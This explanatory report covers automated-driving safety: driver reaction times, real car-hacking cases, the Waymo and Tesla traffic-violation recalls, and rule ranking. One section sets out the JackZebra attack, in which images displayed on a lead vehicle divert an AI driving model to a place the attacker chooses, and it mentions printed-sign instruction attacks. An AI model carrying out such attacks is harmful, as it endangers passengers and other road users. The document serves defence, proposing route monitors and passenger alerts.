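Road designers use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds to work out how far ahead drivers must be able to see. Zhou and colleagues call this the average, but it is a cautious value, chosen to suit nearly everyone. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), it is longer than 90% of drivers need, and normal reaction times range from about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds.

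The National Academies warn against treating a reaction time of 2.5 seconds as "a fixed human attribute". They measure it from when an obstacle becomes visible until the driver begins to respond, for instance by touching the brake pedal. For unexpected obstacles, they give 1.6 seconds in good visibility and 5 seconds or more in poor visibility. Age, distraction, glare and expectations also affect reaction time.

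Recordings of everyday driving show similar reaction times. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reports an average of 1.3 seconds in real crashes and near-crashes, with 90% of drivers reacting within 2.2 seconds. It recommends lowering the design value for reaction time to 2.2 seconds.

These differences decide whether the car in the worked example crashes:

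| Driver starts braking after | Gap left | Braking needed after the wrong acceleration | Braking needed if the car had held its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 33.8 m | 2.8 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |
| 1.6 s | 29.6 m | 3.5 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² |
| 2.2 s | 20.6 m | 5.9 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 15.8 m | 8.3 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |

A driver with the average reaction time of 1.3 seconds avoids the collision with moderate braking. A driver who takes 2.2 seconds must brake at 5.9 metres per second squared to avoid it. That is more than the National Academies' average of 5.4, but slightly less than the 6.2 that Savolainen and colleagues report for rural and faster roads. They also found that a tenth of drivers on those roads braked at 3.6 or less, and such a driver would have to react within about 1.6 seconds. The calculation is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

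Researchers who assume different reaction times can therefore reach different conclusions about the same system. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), another fault-injection study of openpilot, assumed an average reaction time of 1.8 seconds. It concluded that drivers should have enough time to take over, because the average interval between the first alert and the hazard was always longer than that. The same intervals might not have supported this conclusion if the study had assumed 2.5 seconds. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues found that a simulated driver prevented 77.5% of steering-related accidents with a reaction time of 1.0 second, but 40% with a reaction time of 3.5 seconds.

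The steering finding in Zhou and colleagues' study depends less on the driver's exact reaction time. In the study's example, the driver has to begin correcting within 0.95 seconds to keep the car in its lane, so even an average driver, who reacts in 1.3 seconds, would be too late.

### Drivers who supervise

A single number also leaves out how people decide to brake. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications on models in which evidence builds up in the road user's mind until it reaches a threshold. A basic version is

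d*D* = *v* d*t* + *σ* d*W*

where *D* is the accumulated evidence, *v* is the rate at which it builds up and *σ* d*W* is random variation. The driver brakes when *D* reaches the threshold. In traffic, *v* can change from moment to moment, so a car that is rapidly getting closer produces an earlier response than one that is slowly getting closer. The random variation means that the same driver may react at different times in identical situations.

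Such models do better than fixed delays in several of the review's comparisons, but they do not consistently outperform other kinds of models, and researchers tested most of them only on the data used to fit them. Bontje and colleagues excluded studies of drivers taking over from automation, so their review supports the general idea but does not establish how supervising drivers behave.

For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after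 the system disengaged. The danger can therefore keep growing after the driver has taken control.

However, a driver can brake hard enough to avoid a crash even while the time to collision keeps falling. If the closing speed is *c* and the gap is *s*, a steady deceleration of *c*²/(2*s*) is just enough to prevent contact, but the time to collision starts to rise only when the deceleration exceeds *c*²/*s*, which is twice as much.

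Wang and Zhou also found that drivers braked harder when they were closing on the car ahead faster or had less time. In their fitted formula, braking at a given speed and gap is proportional to the closing speed divided by the gap, a measure of how fast the car ahead appears to grow in the driver's view. In the worked example, two seconds of wrong acceleration raise this measure from 0.22 to 0.64 per second, compared with 0.40 if the car had held its speed. An attentive driver therefore has a stronger reason to brake after the wrong command, which a fixed 2.5-second delay does not represent.

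But their recordings include only drivers who took over, not those who never noticed the danger, so they cannot show how often supervision fails.

That risk is greatest in a silent failure, when the driving system does not detect its own error and gives no warning. *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better...?* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary, so it must have drifted much more slowly than in the steering example above, where the car would have moved almost two lane widths in 3.7 seconds.

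Not every driver may take this long to respond to a sudden swerve. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard, 2020) found that response time depends systematically on the severity of the steering failure and on the driver's mental load. However, *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers supervising the system braked later and took over less well after silent failures than when they had been driving themselves.

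Attention may also decline as drivers get used to a system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. Later in the trial, drivers were more likely to turn their eyes and hands to other tasks when using that function than when driving manually. A laboratory volunteer who has just learned to use a system may therefore be more attentive than its owner.

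The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on two crashes from early 2024 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). In both, a Ford under Level 2 control hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver was impaired and speeding. The stopped car was visible for about 5 seconds, but would have been visible for 7.9 seconds at the speed limit.

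The driver in San Antonio was sober and had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. His own car warned him twice in the last 30 seconds that he was looking away from the road. He was checking directions to a charging station, and in the last 5 seconds he looked ahead for a total of about 1 second. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which people who saw a road scene only briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when just 1% of the scenes contained one. A driver whose system rarely makes a mistake also rarely has a hazard to spot.

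A simulated driver who always brakes 2.5 seconds after a hazard becomes visible would easily have avoided the San Antonio crash. About 310 metres would have remained when braking began, enough to stop from 75 mph at a gentle deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared.

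## How a car can be hijacked

Someone who gains influence over a car may want to steal it, strand it or take its passenger somewhere rather than crash it. News reports and research papers use "hijacking" for four things: controlling the car's actuators directly, diverting it to another destination, misusing its remote services, and immobilising it.

### What each kind lets an attacker do

With direct control, the attacker sends commands to the steering, brakes or motor. Driving the car to a chosen place this way is much harder than crashing it, because the attacker needs control of both steering and speed and an up-to-date view of the road. If the radio link delays the picture by half a second, a car travelling at 25 metres per second is already 12.5 metres beyond where the attacker sees it.

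In a diversion, the attacker changes where the car goes but doesn't need to drive it, because the driving system still stays in lane and avoids other traffic. The attacker could alter the stored destination, give false directions through remote assistance or mislead the cameras. The risk is greatest at Level 4, where nobody is responsible for watching the road.

Carmakers offer remote services through a phone app, such as unlocking the doors, starting the car and finding it on a map. An attacker who takes over the owner's account, or the servers behind it, can use the same services. That is enough to steal belongings or follow the owner, but these apps normally can't steer or brake the car.

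Immobilisation stops a car from starting or cuts its power while it is moving. If the car is parked, its owner is stranded, and an attacker might demand payment to release it. On a motorway, a car that loses power at 25 metres per second and slows by about 0.3 metres per second squared falls 60 metres behind steady traffic in 20 seconds. Drivers behind it have far more time to react than after a wrong steering command, if they notice it slowing without brake lights.

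### The Jeep Cherokee in 2015

In 2013, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek described how they had taken control of a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape with a laptop. According to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible*, they had plugged directly into both cars, and Miller considered remote access the big difference in their next project. In that project, they attacked an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system while a journalist from *Wired* was driving. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the project in full.

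The pair disabled the transmission, and the driver had to stop and restart the car to restore it. At lower speeds they could also switch off the engine, brake abruptly or disable the brakes, but they could turn the steering wheel only when the Jeep was in reverse. CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), a warning from a US body that publishes software flaws, describes these conditions. The researchers could also track the car's position and speed. Later in the demonstration they disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

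Some reports made the attack sound more complete. IBTimes UK's *Fiat-Chrysler releases fix for 1.4m vehicles after hackers take control* listed steering and brakes among the functions hackers could control and said they could drive the car at up to 70 mph. The CERT Coordination Center's account does not indicate that hackers could steer the car at that speed.

Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, argued that the attack had required rare expertise, a lot of time and prolonged physical access to a vehicle. That describes the work of finding the flaw. Once Miller and Valasek had done that work on their own car, they could attack similar cars without touching them, as long as they had access to the mobile network the cars used. The company knew of no unlawful remote attack on its vehicles, and Fortune (2015) reported that the company also knew of no injuries.

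Within days of the *Wired* article, Fiat Chrysler had remote access to certain vehicle systems blocked within the mobile network (on 23 July 2015) and then recalled about 1.4 million US vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years, including Ram pickups and the Dodge Viper. *Your Car's Biggest Security Weakness Could Be Somewhere Unexpected* (Öz, 2026) repeats the recall figure. Owners could install the new software themselves or visit a dealer. The network block protected cars without any action by owners or dealers, but it blocked only one route of attack. The CERT Coordination Center called updates necessary but insufficient, and urged carmakers to separate entertainment and communication systems from safety-critical ones.

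### What researchers reached in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the functions researchers reached in five findings published since the start of 2025. A dash means the accounts cited below do not report control of that function.

| Finding | Steering | Brakes | Doors | Location | Starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Leaf, 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | – |
| Subaru, 2025 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
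| Bluetooth flaw in several brands, July 2026 | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| BYD Shark 6, September 2026 | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Two unnamed brands, November 2026 | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the attack on the Leaf reached the steering. PCAutomotive's researchers could have steered the moving car out of its lane, but without control of the accelerator or brakes, they could not have driven it to a place of their choice. They first had to get within Bluetooth range, but could then keep control through the internet. SecurityWeek reports that disclosure began in August 2023 and that Nissan confirmed the findings in January 2024, more than a year before the public presentation. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures.

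The Subaru flaw affected far more cars. Curry writes in *Hacking Subaru* that it gave him and his colleague Shubham Shah access to all vehicles connected to Subaru's Starlink service in the United States, Canada and Japan. To find a particular car, they needed only a detail such as its number plate, or the owner's surname and postcode. They could also retrieve a year of its past locations, accurate to within 5 metres, which is usually enough to work out where the owner lives and works. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report in November 2024, according to SecurityWeek.

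*Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Curry and Shah later found a similar weakness in the login servers of two other car brands. They unlocked and started one test car with its owner present, and wrote that they could have opened a session for any customer on the affected systems. Both carmakers fixed the problem about two hours after hearing of it. Shah also described a separate flaw in one carmaker's Australian systems that could let an attacker use a car's number plate to eventually unlock its doors.

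Other attacks on doors work only when the attacker is nearby. *2 million cars at risk of sneaky Bluetooth hack that unlocks doors* (DeGeurin, 2026) lists Honda, Toyota and Jeep among the affected brands.

Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) describes an unusual case involving the pickup truck of that name. The security company wanted to simulate a manufacturer's remote access to its own cars and show how someone could abuse it, rather than to break in. The work featured in an Australian television documentary. Paganini's *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars* (2026) lists the hack's capabilities as controlling the lights and audio, tracking the truck's location and listening to conversations in the cabin.

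BYD admitted a flaw but said the attack had required physical access, according to Profeta's *Hacker invade BYD Shark, rastreia picape e ouve conversas na cabine*. Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026) reports BYD's complaint about the car's wiring. If BYD is right, the demonstration is poor evidence that a stranger could take over a Shark 6 remotely, which Fortify Labs did not claim to show. But any effect that depended on added wiring would also be poor evidence of what the manufacturer can do remotely.

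In Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, researchers warn that security flaws have moved from the car's own computers to apps and cloud services. McRae (2026), in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, attributes more than a third of flaws to such external sources, so most could still be inside the car. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in standards for future in-vehicle networks. The flaws could let attackers take control of driver-assistance functions.

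### A diversion by the vehicle ahead

None of these attacks made a car drive itself to the wrong place. Sun and colleagues attempted this with JackZebra, a system in which an attacker's vehicle drives about 12 metres ahead of the target and displays images on its rear. The images influence the path that the target's driving model computes, but not through written instructions like those on the printed signs described earlier. A rear-facing camera records how the target responds, and the system adjusts the images to correct the target's path.

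The researchers tested two driving models in a simulator. SimLingo combines images and language, while TCP is a smaller network that predicts a path from images and navigation data. The researchers paired each of 13 ordinary routes with three false ones, which passed through one, two or three junctions and went a different way from the planned route at each one. An attack succeeded if the car came within about 6 metres of the attacker's chosen endpoint before time ran out.

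| Junctions on the false route | SimLingo diverted | TCP diverted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Two | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Three | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All route pairs | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

A third of these routes required only one wrong decision. In the example that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the target should have turned left but followed the attacker straight on, and it reached the endpoint within two seconds of the attacker merging in front of it. The three-junction routes are a better test of a long diversion. The attack succeeded on 10 out of 13 of them, which implies a success rate of about 92% per junction if every junction had the same chance (0.92³ ≈ 0.77). At that rate, the attack would succeed about 42% of the time over ten junctions. This is only a rough extrapolation, because some failures were simulator crashes, and others occurred when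 traffic lights or other cars interfered with the attacker's position or when the road was too narrow.

The attacker needs to know a lot. In the main tests, the attacker had the target model's internal weights, or a model that behaved similarly, and had prepared images using a map and street scenes from the area. The attacker did not have the target's planned route or live outputs. Sun and colleagues assume that someone could obtain the weights after identifying the car's make and model, but this may be difficult with a commercial system.

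A smaller test did not assume that the attacker had the target model's weights. The researchers prepared images on one version of TCP and used them against two other versions on four routes. The car completed the attacker's route in six of the eight combinations of version and route, and covered 79% and 89% of it in the other two. All three versions used the same type of image-processing network, so the result is better evidence that the attack would work on an updated version of a known model than on an unfamiliar model.

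The target had one front camera, satellite positioning, motion sensors and a speedometer, but no radar or lidar. Its navigation data still pointed to the original destination, and the target repeatedly tried to return to its route. The model had the information to make the correct turn, but the image influenced the path more. A system that gave more weight to its map and position might resist the attack better, though Sun and colleagues did not test one.

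Weather and light also affected the attack. On one route, the target followed the attacker all the way in 11 of 14 combinations of these conditions. Heavy rain blurred the display in two of the failures, and low sun reflecting off the attacker's vehicle changed its colours in the third.

The physical trial was much more limited than the simulation. A small model car followed another indoors, with a phone as the display. The car was programmed to go straight, but the images made it steer left by 20.5 degrees on average in one phase and right by 10 to 13 degrees in others. The car had no destination and met no junctions. The trial therefore supports the claim that a display can steer a physical vehicle, but only the simulation provides evidence that a display can divert one to a chosen place.

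### Why a collision check misses a diversion

A collision check compares the car's planned path with the predicted positions of nearby objects over the next few seconds. For a car approaching a green light at 10 metres per second, a five-second check covers about 50 metres of road. If turning left and going straight are both clear of obstacles, both pass the check, even when only the left turn leads to the passenger's destination 3 kilometres away.

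At the next junction, the check starts again from the car's new position. Its inputs do not include the destination, so it cannot detect an earlier wrong turn. Lane checks and command limits do not use the destination either. A car can therefore pass all of these checks for the whole journey and still arrive in the wrong place.

The simulated targets also didn't drive in an obviously abnormal way. Sun and colleagues compared them with cars instructed to take the same routes. The diverted cars changed steering direction slightly less often and had less than half as many recorded hard-braking events. The braking counts are hard to interpret, because an average of 97 per ordinary trip suggests that the simulator counted moments of hard braking instead of separate stops. The diverted cars ran no red lights but committed two stop-sign violations.

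### Monitoring the route

Detecting a diversion requires a check that uses the destination. One simple measure is the extra distance that the car has added to the trip:

*E* = *D* + *R* − *L*

Here *D* is the distance driven so far, *R* is the shortest remaining distance by road to the destination, and *L* is the length of the original route. While the car follows its route, each metre driven adds one metre to *D* and subtracts one from *R*, so *E* stays at zero. If the car drives away from the destination and can only return the same way, each metre driven adds one metre to both *D* and *R*, so *E* grows by two metres.

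For example, a car on a 5-kilometre trip misses a turn after 2 kilometres. After another 300 metres in the wrong direction, it has driven 2.3 kilometres and has 3.3 left, so *E* is 2.3 + 3.3 − 5 = 0.6 kilometres. An alarm set to sound when *E* reaches 500 metres would sound 250 metres past the missed turn, or after 25 seconds at 10 metres per second. That might be soon enough on a long diversion, but too late if the attacker is sending the car to a place just beyond the junction. A lower threshold would give an earlier warning but more false alarms, since roadworks and blocked streets also add distance.

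The reason for a detour can help distinguish a hijacking from an ordinary detour. When a road is closed, the navigation software normally selects a new route and the car follows it. In JackZebra, the planned route turned left but the car went straight. A monitor could raise an alarm as soon as the car leaves a route that hasn't changed, without waiting for the extra distance to build up. It would still raise occasional false alarms, for instance when traffic prevents the car from changing lanes before its turn.

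This comparison fails if the attacker has changed the destination itself, because the car then follows the new route as planned. The monitor needs a separate copy of the destination that the passenger confirmed, and any change should require the passenger's approval. It also needs a reliable reading of the car's position. Sun and colleagues call for defences that check "long-horizon consistency" and compare camera data with maps, satellite positioning and motion sensors. They did not build or test such a monitor, so its detection rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

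### Alerts and a stop control for passengers

A monitor that detects a diversion still has to alert someone who can act. Sun and colleagues give the example of a passenger in an unfamiliar city, who may not recognise a wrong turn. A useful alert would state that the car has left its route, give any reason for the change and offer a way to reach help. The operator would need the alert too, because the passenger may be asleep or the vehicle may be carrying only cash.

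The remote-service cases show how alerts can fail. When Curry and Shah unlocked a friend's Subaru, she received no notification, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Hack in Mom's Subaru Starlink 4 Remote Control, Location, Personal Data* (2025). Mascellino reports that in their later work on the two unnamed brands, they could divert the app's notifications from the owner's phone. Carmakers could reduce this risk by sending a warning to the old contact details whenever someone changes them. They could also show warnings on the car's own screen, but it may be unreliable if the attacker entered through the entertainment system, as in the Jeep.

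A stop control would let a passenger end the trip without convincing anyone that something is wrong. It could work even when the monitor has missed the diversion. But making the car brake immediately would create a new danger, because it might stop in a motorway lane. From 25 metres per second, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes 12.5 seconds and 156 metres to stop. A safer control would make the car pull over at the next suitable place.

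People could misuse even this version. A passenger might stop the car as a prank or press the control by accident. If the control also worked through an app or a server, someone who broke into that service could strand one car or many at once. A physical button that no outside system can operate would prevent that attack, though another passenger could still press it.

Stopping the car can also help the attacker. JackZebra is designed to bring the target to a place the attacker has chosen, and a frightened passenger who presses the stop button might stop the car there, directly behind the attacker's vehicle. Operators could therefore offer a second option, such as driving to a busy, well-lit place while connecting the passenger to staff. This would work only if the car could first get away from the vehicle ahead and then follow its route. The passenger should also be able to cancel a stop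 while the car is still moving, and to open the doors after it stops.

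## How wrong commands lead to traffic-rule violations

The motor carries out an acceleration command the same way whether the light is red or green, so the cause of a violation lies earlier, in how the driving system interprets the road and decides which rule applies. The system can miss a sign or signal, apply the wrong rule, repeat an unlawful habit it learned from human drivers, or choose a lawful manoeuvre and carry it out badly.

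The main cases here come from US investigations and recalls of Tesla and Waymo cars in 2025 and 2026. The regulator is examining them as defects, or possible defects, in the companies' own software, and none was an attack.

### Four ways to break a rule

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs six times and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo reported this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A planner that receives no information about a closure treats the ramp as open and sends normal driving commands.

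Waymo's school-bus violations had a different cause. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while it was still signalling, because the system calculated that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Both rules were reasonable, but the system gave priority to the wrong one. The feature predated the problem, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions, which in turn changed which rule the cars followed.

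A model trained to imitate human drivers could pick up their habit of breaking traffic rules, although Waymo's two recall reports do not attribute any violation to this. On 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, and only one was a Waymo, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A model trained on video of the scene could learn from five examples of drivers breaking the rule, unless its developer removed them or penalised the behaviour later in training.

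The closest case of a lawful plan carried out badly involves police officers directing traffic. Waymo's cars stopped for an officer's hand signal but did not always stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled the software after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. This was therefore partly a perception problem too.

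### Tesla at red lights and in wrong lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 people injured and no deaths.

Eighteen complaints and one media report concerned Teslas that did not stop fully at a red light, did not stay stopped, or failed to detect or display the signal correctly. In six other cases, a car entered a junction on red and crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Some cars had come to a complete stop first, so the system had apparently not just failed to detect the junction. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since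 taken action to address the issue there.

Some wrong-lane reports described cars that entered oncoming lanes during or after a turn, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. NHTSA counted 18 complaints, two media reports and two crash reports of this kind. Another 11 reports described cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane for through traffic. Some complaints alleged more than one violation, so these figures cannot be added together to get a total.

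Because a Level 2 driver remains legally responsible, NHTSA is asking whether these manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by happening too suddenly for the driver to prevent them. Some moves into oncoming lanes reportedly came with little notice. The inquiry is a preliminary evaluation, not a finding of a defect. NHTSA requested more information from Tesla on 3 December 2025 in its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

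On 9 October 2026, NHTSA also began reviewing a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis allegedly exceeding speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

The first known school-bus violation from the August software took place on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo told NHTSA that police had issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November and that there had been no collisions. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens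 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. In November 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so.

Waymo installed new software in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritises keeping out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a signalling school bus.

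The violations continued after the November software change. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November change adjusted how the software ranked two rules, so it could not correct a wrong answer from a person.

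On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to determine whether an earlier Waymo recall had solved the problem behind its school bus incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, also reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

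### Closed lanes and repeated behaviour

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports that its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. California then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide.

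| Behaviour | Vehicles | Software fix | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: red lights and wrong lanes | About 2.88 million | Action at one junction | Preliminary evaluation; information request of December 2025 |
| Waymo: school buses | 3,067 | 5–17 November 2025 | Recall query since 6 November 2026 |
| Waymo: construction zones | 3,871 | 16–29 June 2026 | Further closed-lane recall in November 2026 |
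| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet | Freeway driving halted |
| Waymo: officers' hand signals | 4,488 | Finished 6 November 2026 | Recall filed after the fix |

Because Waymo's cars share their software, a layout of cones that misleads one can mislead others. A software fix also reaches the whole fleet, but it may cover only some of the situations that lead to the violation.

### The red-light rule as a condition over time

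To check a rule automatically, a computer needs an exact definition of each term and a moment at which to apply it. "Stop at a red light" is too vague. If the light changes while a car is in the middle of a junction, the car should leave, but a system that took the words literally would stop there. What matters is whether the light is red when the front of the car crosses the stop line. Let *cross* be true at that moment, and let *red* be true whenever the signal for the car's lane is red. The rule is then

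G (*cross* → ¬*red*)

where G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". This notation is called temporal logic. A program can test the condition at each time step of a recorded trip and find any moment at which the car broke it. Local exceptions, such as turning right on red after a full stop in much of the United States, need extra terms.

A planner must work out in advance whether the car would cross the line on red, because a car already at the line can no longer stop before it. Suppose a light turns amber for three seconds while a car is approaching at 15 metres per second. From 40 metres away, the car would reach the line in 2.7 seconds, before the light turns red. From 50 metres, it would take 3.3 seconds, so the car has to brake at 15² / (2 × 50) = 2.25 metres per second squared. If the planner starts braking 1.5 seconds late, only 27.5 metres remain and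 the car has to brake at 4.1 metres per second squared. Where the law requires drivers to stop on amber if they safely can, the car 40 metres away might have to brake too.

A police officer overrides the light. Let *go* be true while an officer is waving the car through. Let *hold* become true when an officer signals the car to stop, and stay true until the officer waves it on or hands control back to the lights:

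G (*cross* → *go* ∨ (¬*hold* ∧ ¬*red*))

The symbol ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". The definition of *hold* includes memory, so if a lorry hides the officer, *hold* stays true and the car must keep waiting. A system that recalculated *hold* from each camera image alone would lose the instruction as soon as the officer was out of view, and could then drive off, much as the car did in the collision that led to Waymo's recall.

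Now suppose an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light. Countries differ on whether the driver may cross the line to let it pass. Let *make-way* be true only if local law allows this, the car is blocking the ambulance, there is no room to move aside and the space beyond the line is clear. The rule becomes

G (*cross* → *go* ∨ (¬*hold* ∧ (¬*red* ∨ *make-way*)))

| Situation | May the car cross? |
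|---|---|
| Red light, officer waves the car through | Yes |
| Green light, officer has signalled stop and is now hidden | No |
| Red light, ambulance behind, room to move aside | No |
| Red light, ambulance behind, no room, law allows crossing, space clear | Yes |
| The same, but an officer has signalled stop | No |

Exceptions are risky because they permit what the main rule forbids. Waymo's feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles worked much like *make-way*, and it applied in a situation where the cars should not have moved.

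The formula also depends on accurate inputs. If the perception system mistakes a red light for green, *red* is false and the check passes. An input such as *go* is harder to get right, because the system has to recognise both a gesture and the authority of the person making it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. The CHAI experiments exploited a similar weakness by using printed signs to give a model instructions from someone with no authority over traffic.

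### When obeying a rule would cause a crash

A car is waiting at a red light when a lorry approaches from behind at 15 metres per second. The lorry is 30 metres away and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, so it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the car stays where it is, the lorry hits it at 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h).

If the car instead pulls away at once at 2 metres per second squared, both vehicles are moving at 6 metres per second after three seconds, with 7.5 metres between them. The car avoids the impact, but it has driven 9 metres, through a red light, and needs more room to stop. Pulling away is a good choice if the junction is empty, but a terrible one if a bus is crossing, because the car could hit it.

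The strict red-light rule forbids this escape. Designers could add another exception, but they cannot list every emergency in advance, so a driving system also needs a way to rank its rules when it cannot satisfy them all.

Suppose the system estimates that crossing the line carries a 1% risk of collision. Staying put carries a 3% risk if the lorry will probably stop, and a 90% risk if it almost certainly cannot. These figures are invented, and far higher than a real system should accept in ordinary driving, but they show how four ranking methods differ.

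| Ranking method | 3% risk if the car stays | 90% risk if the car stays |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law always comes first | Stay | Stay |
| Lowest collision risk always comes first | Cross | Cross |
| Weighted costs: 1,000 for a collision, 50 for crossing on red | Stay (30 against 60) | Cross (900 against 60) |
| Law comes first while collision risk is below 5% | Stay | Cross |

A car that always puts the law first is predictable, but it would obey a traffic rule even when breaking it would avoid a collision. If the car puts collision risk first instead, it would run a red light for any reduction in estimated risk, however small, and the estimate may be wrong. A similar priority may have contributed to the seven construction-zone incursions of 18 May, which Waymo attributed to a system that wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.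 A closed lane protects workers whom the car may not have detected yet, so following the rule can prevent harm that the car's own risk estimate misses.

With weighted costs, the system can balance a serious danger against a minor violation, but small penalties add up. If one plan breaks six minor rules at 50 points each, it scores 300, so the system prefers a plan with a 25% chance of a collision, which scores 250. A fixed risk limit prevents this, but someone has to choose the limit, and when the estimated risk is close to it, a tiny error in the estimate can change the decision. Designers can also choose to rank only some pairs of rules, for example putting pedestrians' safety above lane markings but leaving two minor parking rules unranked. The system then needs another way to choose between plans that break different unranked rules.

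### How often a violation ends in a collision

A car can run a red light at an empty junction without hitting anything, but other violations end in a crash. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Tesla Model 3 in New Jersey ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, and that the company's own data confirmed its driver-assistance software was engaged.

Collisions can also happen without a missed signal. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries (NHTSA, 2026). Checking for red lights and stop signs would not have prevented this collision.

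The share of violations that lead to collisions is unknown. In NHTSA's Tesla inquiry, 14 of the 58 incidents, or 24%, involved a crash or fire. That figure probably overstates the risk, because companies have to report certain crashes, but a driver whose car runs a red light without incident may never complain.

Waymo reported no collisions in its 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November 2026, but 11 incidents are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If each incident had carried an independent 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no collisions at all.

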